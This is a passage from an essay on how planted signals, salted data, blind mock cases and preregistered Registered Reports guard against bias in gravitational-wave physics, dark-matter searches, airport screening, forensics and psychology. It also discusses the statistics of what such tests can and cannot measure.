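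The exercises also forced the physicists to decide how much evidence was enough. Kanner and Weinstein write that before 2011 it was unclear whether any level of evidence would have satisfied the whole collaboration. Collins thinks the data alone could not have settled the matter, because the analysis relied on assumptions that nobody could prove by calculation or logic, so the physicists had to agree on them. The little dogs are a good example, since there are reasonable arguments both for keeping them and for removing them. It is better to debate that choice before a real discovery depends on it.

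Kanner and Weinstein think the main benefit was that everyone had a reason to doubt their own view. People eager for a discovery had to remember that the signal might be fake, while people who thought the detectors were too weak to find anything could not simply dismiss the event as noise, because it might be an injection.

This argument applies better to the enthusiasts than to the sceptics. A sceptic could vote that Big Dog was a signal while privately betting that it was planted, and so never had to accept that the detectors had recorded a real wave. That made a unanimous vote easier to reach than it would have been for a real discovery. In 2015, when the signal was real and stronger, some researchers still argued for waiting for a second one before claiming a detection.

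Analysts could reasonably have bet that Big Dog was a blind injection. The search that found it also set upper limits on how often such mergers happen, and mergers at those rates would have produced about 2.3 detections on average. The limits were 100 to 1,000 times higher than astronomers' realistic estimates, which implied about 0.002 to 0.02 real detections. An analyst who saw an even chance that the injectors had planted a merger should have put the odds that Big Dog was an injection at 25 to 1 or higher. Even the most optimistic estimates would have given odds of about 2 to 1.

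The physicists therefore spent six months working hard on a candidate that was probably a fake. Kanner and Weinstein say that the uncertainty "really messed with our minds" and that they wondered every day whether the whole effort was a joke. Weinstein's slides describe the temptation to decide that an event is probably an injection, dismiss it and get some sleep. When Collins followed the Equinox Event, he looked for signs that this suspicion made people search less carefully, and concluded that they mostly managed to suspend their disbelief. He observed them closely for 18 months, but he had no comparable team that knew its data contained no fakes, so he could not measure how much the suspicion reduced their effort.

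### Ruling out a fake in 2015

On 14 September 2015, almost exactly five years after Big Dog, LIGO's detectors recorded another chirp, now known as GW150914. The physicists had rebuilt the detectors to make them much more sensitive, and the first observing run of the new version, Advanced LIGO, was due to start four days later.

Within a few hours, Weinstein and others asked on a conference call whether the event was an injection. Mike Landry, one of the 2010 injectors, told them that it was not a blind injection and that this test period had no blind injection team. They doubted him, so they checked the data channel where a blind injection would leave traces and found nothing. Jeff Kissel, who was in charge of hardware injections, recorded in the electronic logbook that there had been none during the event.

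The physicists also considered a rogue injection by a disgruntled colleague or former employee. Such a person would have needed exactly the right waveform, with matching timing, strength and phase in two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart, and would have had to remove every trace from the data channels. The physicists checked dozens of channels and found nothing that looked like an injection. Weinstein says that they could not work out how to do it themselves. This does not rule out a rogue injection, but one would have taken extraordinary skill.

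If the wave had arrived a few days later, during the observing run, a blind injection team might have been active, and Landry might have been sworn to secrecy. The physicists might then have had to analyse the first real gravitational wave for months without knowing whether it was a fake, as they had with Big Dog.

The physicists started from the 2010 checklist and the old detection committee's procedures. The chance that noise would produce such a strong event was less than 2 in 10 million, which met the five-sigma standard that Big Dog had missed. Kanner and Weinstein remember the first few days as surprisingly calm, and they credit the earlier drill. Both had worked on Big Dog, so they are not neutral, but the physicists did have a procedure to follow and people who had used it before. Collins at first assumed that the event was another false alarm, but three days later he had decided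 that it was real.

Weinstein concedes that a purist would not call the analysis truly blind. He explains that the analysts needed about ten days of data to measure the background well enough for a five-sigma claim, and ideally would not have looked at the event until then. But they had already seen it, because they wanted to alert astronomers before any flash of light from the source faded. Their checks on the data could also turn up new kinds of glitch that they had to deal with afterwards.

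A second probable signal arrived on 12 October and persuaded nearly everyone that they had enough evidence to publish. A third signal, this one unmistakable, followed in late December. The collaborations announced the discovery in February 2016. The physicists also injected copies of GW150914 into the detectors, this time openly, to test their programs.

Biwer and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Advanced LIGO's first observing run had included no blind injections and that none were planned for future runs. Analysts had less need for fake signals by then because they could practise on the real mergers the detectors were recording.

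## What an injection test measures

A planted signal can test whether the detector and software recover it and whether the people who examine it reach the right verdict, but not whether those people would announce a discovery when the data contain only noise. These abilities take very different numbers of trials to measure.

Physicists can easily measure how often a search finds injected signals. If they add 10,000 software injections to recorded data and the search finds 9,000, the detection rate is 90%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. That rate applies only to signals of the kinds and strengths they injected, and injecting only strong signals would make even a poor search look good. But physicists can test human judgement on only a few injections, because a collaboration may spend months debating each candidate.

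### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a team judges each planted signal correctly with some unknown probability $p$, independently each time. The chance that it gets all $n$ right is $p^n$. The 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true probability were lower than that, a perfect score would be a piece of luck worse than one in twenty.

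| Planted signals, all found | Lower bound on the detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The unanimous vote on Big Dog therefore doesn't rule out that the team would reject most real waves of the same kind. To show that it would accept at least 95% of them, the team would need 59 such exercises without a miss, or 93 with one miss. At six months each, 59 exercises would take about 30 years.

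A single exercise can uncover a fault, such as a broken program or a missing rule, because one example is enough to prove that the fault exists, but it cannot measure how often the team would be right. Common faults are more likely to be found. A fault that spoils 30% of signals has a 30% chance of showing up in the first exercise and a 97% chance within ten, while a fault that spoils 1% of signals has only about a 10% chance of showing up within ten.

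### Trials with nothing in them

Suppose two teams each receive ten planted signals and announce all ten. Their scores are identical, although one team is careful and the other announces everything it sees. When both teams then receive ten stretches of data with nothing planted, the careless team announces nine discoveries and the careful team announces none.

The ratio that measures the weight of a report is about 1.0/0.9, or 1.1, for the careless team, so its announcements are nearly worthless as evidence. For the careful team the denominator is uncertain, because zero false alarms in ten empty trials shows only that the false-alarm probability is below 26% (1 minus the result of the same formula). Even with both probabilities at their worst bounds, the careful team's ratio is 0.74/0.26, or nearly 3.

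As in LIGO's exercises, the teams must not know which trials are empty, or they could score perfectly without any judgement. The people who run the test should decide at random whether to plant anything, because the teams may otherwise guess the pattern.

Searches already include empty trials, since most of the data contain no planted signal. But an empty stretch tests people's judgement only if noise produces something that looks like a signal, which is rare. LIGO's time shifts measure how often noise produces a strong candidate, but not how often a committee would believe it.

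### Salt in dark-matter data

Dark-matter searches besides CDMSlite also salt their data with fake events. LUX, a detector deep underground in South Dakota, contained 250 kilograms of liquid xenon. A particle that hits the xenon produces a flash of light and frees electrons, which drift to the surface and produce a second flash. The relative brightness of the two flashes helps to show whether the particle hit a nucleus, as dark matter should, or an electron, as most background radiation does.

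*Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (Akerib, Alsum and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team made fake events, called salt, from calibration data that the analysts could not see. The team paired recorded flashes so that their ratio matched that of a hit on a nucleus. It drew the number and energies of the fake events at random, and someone outside the collaboration kept the list of when they occurred. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019), a thesis, says that there were around 100 fake events and that LUX preferred salt to a hidden box because a box can conceal faults.

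Salt did not reveal every fault either. After removing the fakes, the team found two kinds of faulty event that its cuts had let through. In one kind, about 80% of the first flash landed on a single light sensor at the edge of the detector, which suggests that the light had leaked in from outside. The other came from energy deposited in the gas above the liquid. The team added two cuts after it had seen the unsalted data, but this left little room for bias because it tuned them only on calibration data and each keeps more than 99% of genuine signals. The salt may even have helped hide these faults, since an analyst who sees an odd event among the candidates can dismiss it as a badly made fake.

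For the 2024 search by LUX's successor, LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), the team added eight fake signals to the data, and seven passed every cut, according to slides by Cottle (2025). After removing the fakes, the team had 1,220 events and made no further changes. Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues (2024) found no excess over the expected background in *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure of the LUX-ZEPLIN*. Seven out of eight gives a lower bound of only 53% on the chance that a real signal would pass, so the team measured that chance with calibration data instead.

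In LZ's next search, for lighter particles, 20 events passed the cuts. One was salt, and the team again made no changes after removing it. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (Akerib, Al Musalhi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the other 19 to neutrinos from the Sun and to unrelated flashes that happened to pair up. The team found no sign of dark matter, but the evidence for the neutrinos reached 4.5 sigma.

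That search could, by design, have contained no fakes. Akerib and colleagues give a 90% chance of zero to three fakes, and Uson (2026), in *Latest results from the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment*, gives a 97% chance of zero to four. Both figures fit an average of about 1.7 fakes, which would leave about one such search in six with none. CDMSlite's rules, by contrast, guaranteed at least 280 fakes (there were 393), so an analyst who knew the rules could be sure some of the candidates were fake.

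In these experiments, salt is mainly a form of blinding. It does not test human judgement as LIGO's injections did, because the teams remove it before anyone decides whether they have discovered something.

Like Loer, *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) warns that believable fakes are hard to make. Analysts can also recognize fakes if there are more of them than earlier results allow for a real signal, so LZ kept the rate of its 2024 salt below the limit from its previous search.

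A recent LZ event may fall outside this protection. Penn State's *Experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) reports a single collision that the collaboration has great difficulty explaining as ordinary radiation, in a part of the data it had not examined before. The evidence is below the threshold for a discovery. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026) gives the energy as 248 keV and says the team had removed a radioactive calibration source from the opposite side of the detector 25 minutes before the event. UC Santa Barbara calls the event LZ.230616. If the name records the date, 16 June 2023, the event happened 17 days before LZ began to add salt, so the physicists judging it would know it was not a planted fake. The collaboration is now analysing about twice as much data, which should show whether there are more such events.

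### Weapons projected onto luggage

Airport screeners search for weapons in bags that almost never contain one, and people are more likely to miss rare things. One remedy is to add artificial signals to the work. Schwaninger and Wales trace this idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Many airports now use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides about the bag, the system reveals whether the software had added a threat.

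Airports can project fake images often enough to measure each screener's detection rate. Records from one European airport cover 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners over four years, or about 1,650 images per screener. For a screener who catches 80% of the fakes, the standard error of the measured rate is 4 percentage points after 100 images and 1 point after 1,650. At that airport, about 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten.

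The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. There were 1,184 of these tests for 474 screeners, or about 2.5 each. A screener who passes two covert tests out of two has shown a detection probability of at least 22%, which is useless for judging an individual. But across all the screeners, scores on the projected images predicted results in the covert tests. The airport could therefore measure its screeners with frequent, inexpensive projected images and use the rarer, more realistic covert tests to check that measurement.

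False alarms are also easy to count, because nearly every bag without a projected image contains no threat. An airport can compare how often its screeners stop harmless bags with how many fakes they catch. It needs both figures because a screener who stopped every bag would catch every fake.

The images are not always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners judged that 24% of a sample of images had visible artifacts and that 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or float at 45 degrees above neatly packed clothes. If screeners instantly recognised 24% of the fakes and caught 75% of the rest, their measured detection rate would be $0.24 + 0.76 \times 0.75$, or 81%, although they would catch only 75% of real weapons. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener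 Performance* recommends a large library of images that represent the items screeners have to find. With a small library, screeners could presumably learn to recognise the pictures.

The projected images also change the behaviour they measure. They make weapons seem more common, which helps screeners notice them, so the measured detection rate applies to people who regularly see fake weapons. An airport that ran the system for a month and then switched it off would probably overestimate how well its screeners performed afterwards. This matters less if the system stays on, but it is a problem for any short test that plants a signal in half of its trials, because people will be more alert than they are in ordinary work. A tester needs many planted signals to measure a rate precisely, but planting many makes the test less like the real task.

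Attention also declines during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study that used projected fake images to track screeners at checkpoints. When the workload was high, the share of fakes they caught fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. A five-minute test would miss this decline. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU allows screeners to inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

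### Mock cases in a crime laboratory

Crime laboratories in the United States have to test their analysts periodically to keep their accreditation, but the analysts normally know they are being tested and may work more carefully than usual. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center began mixing mock cases with its real ones. The center reported that by November 2016 analysts in five sections did not know whether they were working on a real case or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

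*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports results for examiners who judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or cartridge cases. Between December 2015 and June 2021, the examiners completed 51 mock cases involving 570 determinations, and the laboratory found no unsatisfactory results. However, they called 40.3% of the comparisons with a definite right answer inconclusive.

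If the 570 determinations had been independent, zero mistakes would put the error rate below about 0.5%. But each case involved several determinations, presumably often by the same examiner on the same evidence. If we treat each case as a single trial, the upper bound rises to 5.7%.

For a defendant, the most dangerous mistake is a match with the wrong gun, which an examiner can make only when the items came from different guns. These pairs are the equivalent of LIGO's empty trials, so the false-alarm rate depends on how many of them the laboratory included, rather than on the total of 570. An examiner who calls every difficult comparison inconclusive will make few mistakes, so a record without errors may reflect caution as much as skill. That caution is reasonable in a criminal case, but a fair report has to give the share of inconclusive answers along with the share of errors, as Neuman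 and colleagues did.

Houston also sent its fingerprint examiners 376 prints in 144 mock cases. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, explains that the examiners first had to decide whether each print was good enough to search for in a database. Researchers scored the prints' quality with software to find out whether clarity affected the examiners' conclusions. The scores are a useful check on realism, because mock prints clearer than real ones would make the examiners look better than they are.

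*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that Houston did all this without a substantial increase in its budget, which undermines the common assumption that blind testing is not feasible in forensic science. Smaller laboratories would find it harder, because many have no separate quality division to invent the cases and keep them secret, and because they handle fewer cases and so would take longer to collect enough results. They could pool their results. If ten laboratories each completed 51 independent mock cases without an error, the upper bound on their average error rate would be 0.6%, compared with 5.7% for one laboratory alone, although the average could still mask one careless laboratory.

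## Preregistration and Registered Reports in psychology

Physicists can hide an answer from the people analysing the data because someone else can keep the information needed to reveal it. This is harder in psychology, where a researcher usually recruits the participants, watches the data arrive and analyses them on her own computer. Psychologists have mostly tried to prevent motivated analysis by preregistering a plan before there are any results to see. In a Registered Report, a journal also reviews the plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are.

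### What a plan fixes

Researchers usually preregister a study by uploading the plan to an online registry such as the Open Science Framework, which stamps it with the date and prevents later changes. They can make the plan public immediately or keep it private until they finish the study.

A useful plan for the Beatles experiment would have named the songs to compare, the outcome to measure, the rule for stopping data collection and any adjustments. Simmons and colleagues could still have adjusted for the fathers' ages after seeing the data, but a reader who compared the article with the plan would have noticed the change and asked for the unadjusted p-value.

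Researchers who preregister may still explore their data, as long as they label the extra analyses as exploratory. The p-value of an exploratory analysis is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many other analyses the researchers might have reported instead.

A dishonest researcher can finish a study and register the plan afterwards. Pick, Takola and colleagues class this as deliberate misconduct in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Preregistration only makes it harder to bias an analysis by accident.

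Preregistration does not prevent selective publication. If 20 teams each preregister a test of the same nonexistent effect and journals publish only the one that reaches p < 0.05 by chance, the only published study of the effect will be a preregistered false positive.

A registry could reveal the 19 missing studies, but only if people search it. *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a PLOS Blogs account of a 2024 workshop at the Royal Society in London, reports that one speaker's worst example was anaesthesiology. Only 12% of systematic reviews in that field had searched clinical trial registries, although trial registration is routine.

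### How a Registered Report works

The neuroscientist Chris Chambers brought the Registered Report to the journal Cortex. Chambers, in *A vaccine against bias*, sets out the procedure.

In a Registered Report, researchers submit an introduction, methods and an analysis plan before they collect any data. Reviewers ask whether the question matters, whether the hypotheses make sense, and whether another laboratory could repeat the study from the description. They also look for gaps in the plan that would let the researchers choose among analyses later. The journal Cortex requires 90% power. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 85 people per group at 90% power, compared with 63 at the more usual 80%.

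The authors also have to name quality checks that do not depend on their hypothesis. In a study of how alcohol affects thinking, for example, they might use a standard questionnaire to confirm that the participants were drunk. This works rather like an injection in a gravitational-wave detector, because an experiment that misses an effect that should certainly be there gives little evidence that a new effect is absent. The checks also let the journal reject a study for being badly run without rejecting studies for unwelcome results.

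If the reviewers are satisfied, often after asking for changes, the journal gives the study in-principle acceptance. It will publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan, pass the quality checks and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. The authors collect the data only after this acceptance. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), they can make only minor changes to the plan after that, and only with the editor's approval.

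The authors then submit the complete article for a second review. The introduction and methods must match the accepted version, and the results must include every planned analysis. The authors can add other analyses if they label them exploratory. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, that the quality checks worked and that the conclusions are justified. Dull results and new doubts about the design are not grounds for recommending rejection. If reviewers notice a flaw that the first review missed, the authors usually just discuss it in the article, as Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*.

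Reviewing a study without its results also protects reviewers from their own preferences, as it did at BABAR. Nosek and Lakens (2014) point out in *Registered Reports* that people who know a result can easily invent reasons to dismiss it. Before the data exist, a reviewer who wants to protect a famous finding has to say which conditions a fair test requires. If the reviewer demands too many, the finding begins to look trivial.

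Nosek and Lakens edited a journal issue made up entirely of preregistered replications of earlier studies. They received 36 initial proposals and accepted 14. Two studies initially had far fewer participants than planned, and the editors required the researchers to recruit more before accepting the articles.

Outright rejection at the second review is very rare. Chambers and Tzavella report that it had never happened at the three journals where Chambers handles Registered Reports. This could mean that authors nearly always keep to their plans, or that reviewers are reluctant to break the journal's promise to publish.

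### From drug trials to psychology journals

Medical researchers created the first study registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients. From the mid-1980s they built others to track unpublished trials. The United States passed a law in 1997 requiring trial registration and opened its public registry in 2000. By 2005 an international committee of medical editors had made registration a condition of publication.

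None of these rules required a journal to publish anything. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals should judge studies by their methods alone. A parapsychology journal founded by Martin Johnson in the 1970s did this, but mainstream psychologists ignored the idea for decades.

That changed after 2011, when a leading psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show psychic ability. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, recall that critics soon realised their complaints about Bem's methods also applied to much ordinary psychology. In 2012 another journal rejected one of Chambers's papers because an analysis that did not affect its conclusions was not statistically significant. He published an open letter refusing to work with that journal again. Within weeks he joined the board of Cortex and proposed the Registered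 Reports format, which Cortex launched in May 2013.

By 2024 more than 350 journals offered Registered Reports, but many had probably published few or none. When Chambers and Tzavella counted, 295 journals offered the format and only 81 had published a completed one, for a total of 483 articles. Most psychology articles are still not preregistered in any form. Pick and colleagues cite estimates that 7% to 16% were in 2022. For *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, Tsai, Cheng and colleagues screened 4,693 records in sport and exercise science and selected only 14 to read in full.

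### Fewer successes

Ordinary journals and hopeful analysts both favour positive results, so Registered Reports should contain fewer of them if the format reduces bias. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles chosen at random from those that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each article was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

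The 96% is not believable as a record of all the research psychologists do. If every hypothesis they tested were true, studies with 80% power would confirm only about 80% of them. Some failures must therefore have gone unpublished or turned into successes during the analysis. (Scheel and colleagues also counted partial support as a success, which raises the figure.)

It is harder to say why the Registered Reports succeeded so much less often. If the studies had 90% power and chance were the only source of error, a 44% success rate would mean that 46% of the hypotheses were true. Perhaps psychologists are right about half the time, and the format lets readers see it. But the people who write Registered Reports may also test different kinds of hypotheses from other psychologists.

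Chambers and Tzavella suggest that authors who are sure of publication may take more risks. According to PLOS Blogs, Anne Scheel said at the London workshop that the most prestigious journals do not offer the format, so a researcher who expects a spectacular result has a reason to avoid it. Both behaviours would leave Registered Reports with fewer of the hypotheses that were most likely to succeed.

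Registered Reports also contain many replications, which often fail. Chambers and Tzavella say that about half the hypotheses in published Registered Reports come from original studies, and the rest from replications. In the large replication project that Crane used, only 37% of findings replicated. If the replications among the 71 Registered Reports had succeeded at that rate, the original studies would have had to succeed 51% of the time to give 44% overall. Even if every replication had failed, the original studies would have succeeded only 88% of the time. Replications therefore explain at most part of the gap, although the 50% share comes from a different sample.

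O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made a better comparison by matching each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, with as similar a topic and design as she could find. She also counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, the Registered Reports at least partly supported 46% of their hypotheses and the ordinary articles 78%. This gap of 32 percentage points is still large, but much smaller than the 52 points in the earlier comparison. Matching on topic does not remove differences in how risky the hypotheses were or how careful the authors were.

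### A test case with no real effects

From 1976 to 1993, Martin Johnson's European Journal of Parapsychology published both ordinary articles and studies that the editors had accepted before the researchers collected any data. If psychic powers do not exist, every significant result in the journal is a false positive, so any difference in how often the two formats reported significant results can't be due to one group testing more true hypotheses.

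Wiseman and colleagues examined 60 of these papers. They removed the front pages, which revealed the format, and put the papers in random order before two of them recorded the results. In the ordinary articles, 66 of 232 tests (28%) were significant. In the studies accepted in advance, 11 of 131 (8%) were significant, which is close enough to the expected 5% that chance could explain the difference.

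These figures give a rough estimate of $e$, the chance that a team reports a nonexistent effect for reasons other than noise. At a threshold of 0.05, a rate of 28% implies that $e$ was about 0.23 in the ordinary articles, and a rate of 8% implies about 0.03 in those accepted in advance. If the studies had 80% power to detect a real psychic effect, a positive result would have multiplied the odds that the effect was real by 2.8 in an ordinary article and by 9.5 in one accepted in advance.

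The estimate for the ordinary articles is probably too high, because researchers may have left failed experiments unpublished. Researchers also chose which format to use, and the more cautious ones may have preferred early acceptance. As far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the editors did not keep the original proposals, so nobody can check whether the researchers followed them.

### Preregistration without the promise

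The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, is much weaker. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) drew 900 articles at random from 90 psychology journals and compared them with preregistered studies. Results were positive in 64% of the preregistered studies and 79% of the others, and the median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.16 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others. Toth and colleagues (2021) found 48% positive results with preregistration and 66% without. But Pick and colleagues note that both teams mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, so the difference could come mainly from the Registered Reports.

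Olmo van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies, none of them Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They found positive results in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. With samples of this size, they would probably have detected a gap of ten percentage points. The average effect was smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 versus 0.36), but chance could explain the difference.

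| Comparison | Positive results with a plan | Positive results in other articles |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports, psychology (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% |
| Registered Reports, matched articles (O’Mahony) | 46% | 78% |
| Early acceptance, parapsychology (Wiseman and colleagues) | 8% | 28% |
| Mixture of both formats (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% |
| Mixture of both formats (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% |
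| Preregistration only (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69% | 68% |

The last comparison may be too harsh on preregistration. For the preregistered studies, Van den Akker and colleagues looked up the results for the registered hypotheses. The other articles had no such list, so the team counted nearly every reported result. Minor results are less likely to be positive than the main one, which may be why their figure of 68% for ordinary articles is so far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found. If the ordinary articles' main hypotheses succeeded more than 68% of the time, the comparison would hide a real difference between ordinary and preregistered studies.

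They did find that researchers who preregister run larger studies. The median sample was 216 people, against 116 in the other articles, and 55% of the preregistered studies justified their sample size with a power calculation, against 23%. Larger samples are a benefit, but they make smaller effects harder to interpret. A correlation has to exceed about 0.18 to be significant with 116 people, but only about 0.13 with 216. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore publish smaller effects from larger studies, even if nobody has biased the analysis.

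There is some evidence from economics that the detail of the plan matters. Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test results from experiments for signs that researchers had pushed p-values below the significance threshold. Registration alone made no difference, but researchers who had also written a full analysis plan showed fewer signs of doing so.

Wiseman and colleagues describe a comparison by Kaplan and Irvin (2015) of trials that tested drugs or dietary supplements against heart disease. Of the trials published before 2000, when registration became compulsory, 57% reported a significant effect, compared with 8% of those published afterward.

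Registration is a plausible cause. A heart trial has a few obvious outcomes, such as deaths and heart attacks, and a team that has to name its main outcome in advance can no longer switch to whichever one improved. Psychologists have far more choices, which may be why a brief registration helps them less. But Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Better standard treatment, for example, would make it harder for any new drug to show an additional benefit. A PLOS Blogs post also expresses doubt that the minimal information in trial registries can do much to prevent biased analysis.

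### What reviewers think of the articles

Counting positive results does not directly measure research quality, so Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked other researchers to judge it. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary articles on similar topics. In half the pairs, the two articles had the same first or corresponding author or came from the same journal. The reviewers scored eight qualities before they learned the results, seven afterwards and four after finishing the article.

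The Registered Reports scored much higher for rigour of methods and analysis and for overall quality. They scored about the same for novelty and creativity, which counters a common worry that advance planning produces boring research. Chambers and Tzavella add that the pattern held among reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about the format.

The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) acknowledges that the study was observational. The Center promotes Registered Reports and runs the Open Science Framework. Nobody assigned authors to a format, and careful authors may have written better articles in either. The same objection applies to a comparison of how often other people could reproduce the published numbers from the authors' data and code. According to Chambers and Tzavella, this was possible for 57% of 35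 Registered Reports, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier study.

### Vague plans and undisclosed changes

A plan restricts an analyst only if it is specific. A preregistration that says "We will exclude participants who responded too fast" allows every cut-off that Simmons and colleagues found in published articles. A researcher could try them all and still claim to have followed the plan.

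Many plans are at least this vague. O'Mahony cites a study in which people tried to count the hypotheses in preregistrations and agreed as little as 14% of the time. If readers cannot agree on how many predictions a researcher made, they cannot tell whether the researcher later left one out.

Peer review does not seem to make hypotheses easier to identify. O’Mahony could clearly identify 69% of the hypotheses in the average Registered Report and 68% in the average ordinary article. She also looked for signs that authors had rewritten their hypotheses to fit the results, and found none among 12 Registered Reports and some among 12 ordinary articles. Twelve articles are too few to settle much, since finding none in 12 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 22%.

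Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. According to PLOS Blogs, Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) analysed the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal Psychological Science. Only three studies either followed the plan completely or disclosed every change. Fourteen included analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those disclosed that the analyses were unplanned. Five left out results of planned analyses, and two of those explained why.

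Researchers are sometimes right to change a plan, for instance when they discover a mistake in it, and PLOS Blogs points out that Claesen and colleagues counted very minor and debatable changes as deviations. But if an unplanned analysis looks like a planned one, researchers can still choose their analysis after seeing the data, which preregistration is meant to prevent. Such an analysis may also do more harm than it would in an ordinary article, because the preregistration badge encourages readers to trust it.

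Readers can discover such changes only if they can see the plan. Chambers and Tzavella say that in 2018 only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted Registered Reports required authors to make the accepted plan public. The first version of the rules at Cortex lacked this requirement, and other journals had copied them. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's paper, 87% of 213 journals required it.

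Even readers who have the plan may struggle to check an article against it. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that tried to reproduce the results of 64 articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the final data set. From the raw data, they could fully reproduce only 28%, and for 37% they could not reproduce the results at all. To get from the raw data to the final data set, the original researchers had cleaned the data, excluded participants and constructed their variables. A plan should specify those choices, but for many articles an outsider could not work out what the researchers had done.

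### A retraction over preregistration

*High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, looked like strong evidence that good research habits make findings more replicable. Four laboratories produced 16 new findings and then tried to replicate them. They succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with about half in earlier replication projects. Protzko and colleagues attributed this to large samples, preregistration, openness and confirmatory tests.

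The journal retracted the article in September 2024. A critique by Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer had led to an investigation that lasted more than seven months, according to Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, a post on a statistics blog. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the article said that the authors had preregistered its measures and analyses, but they had not preregistered the ones that supported the claim in its title. The editors also found that the authors had selected outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data" and had misstated the hypotheses the project was designed to test. The authors accepted the retraction because they had wrongly described the whole project as preregistered, but they disputed the other concerns.

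Leif Nelson, who helped write *False-Positive Psychology*, and Brian Nosek, who co-founded the Center for Open Science, were among the paper's co-authors, and both knew the danger well. The journal's editors and reviewers had accepted the claim of preregistration before two outsiders tested it. The case strongly supports Simmons and colleagues' view that these problems arise among honest researchers, and it shows why every claim of preregistration needs to be checked against the plan itself.

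The 16 findings may well be sound, since the retraction concerned how the article combined and described them. But researchers can no longer cite it as evidence that preregistration makes findings more replicable.

### What a better test would need

Researchers choose whether to use a plan, which weakens every comparison of articles with and without one. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a conference summary of a review of the research on Registered Reports in psychology, describes the evidence as limited. Conway had cited the comparison of 193 pairs to suggest that psychologists might drop preregistration altogether. In *I’ve Read the Evidence People Sent Me In Favor of Preregistration* (2026), he moves slightly towards the view of preregistration's supporters after reading the studies they sent him, but still thinks it deserves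 only a small role.

His scepticism is reasonable for ordinary preregistration, but the evidence for Registered Reports is stronger. There were large gaps in both O'Mahony's matched comparison and the parapsychology journal, and dismissing them would require a different explanation for each. Researchers who choose the format may still be more careful, which could explain part of both gaps.

Registered Reports also have drawbacks. The first review usually delays the start of work by several months, which is difficult for researchers on short contracts. If an ethics committee must also approve the exact plan, researchers may have to go back and forth between the committee and the journal. At the London workshop, Simine Vazire raised the concern that researchers may never run a study if a journal rejects the plan, whereas an ordinary article is rejected only after the study has been done.

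These drawbacks do not seem to have deterred early-career researchers. At Cortex, PhD students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of the Registered Reports submitted, compared with 67% of a sample of ordinary articles, according to Chambers and Tzavella.

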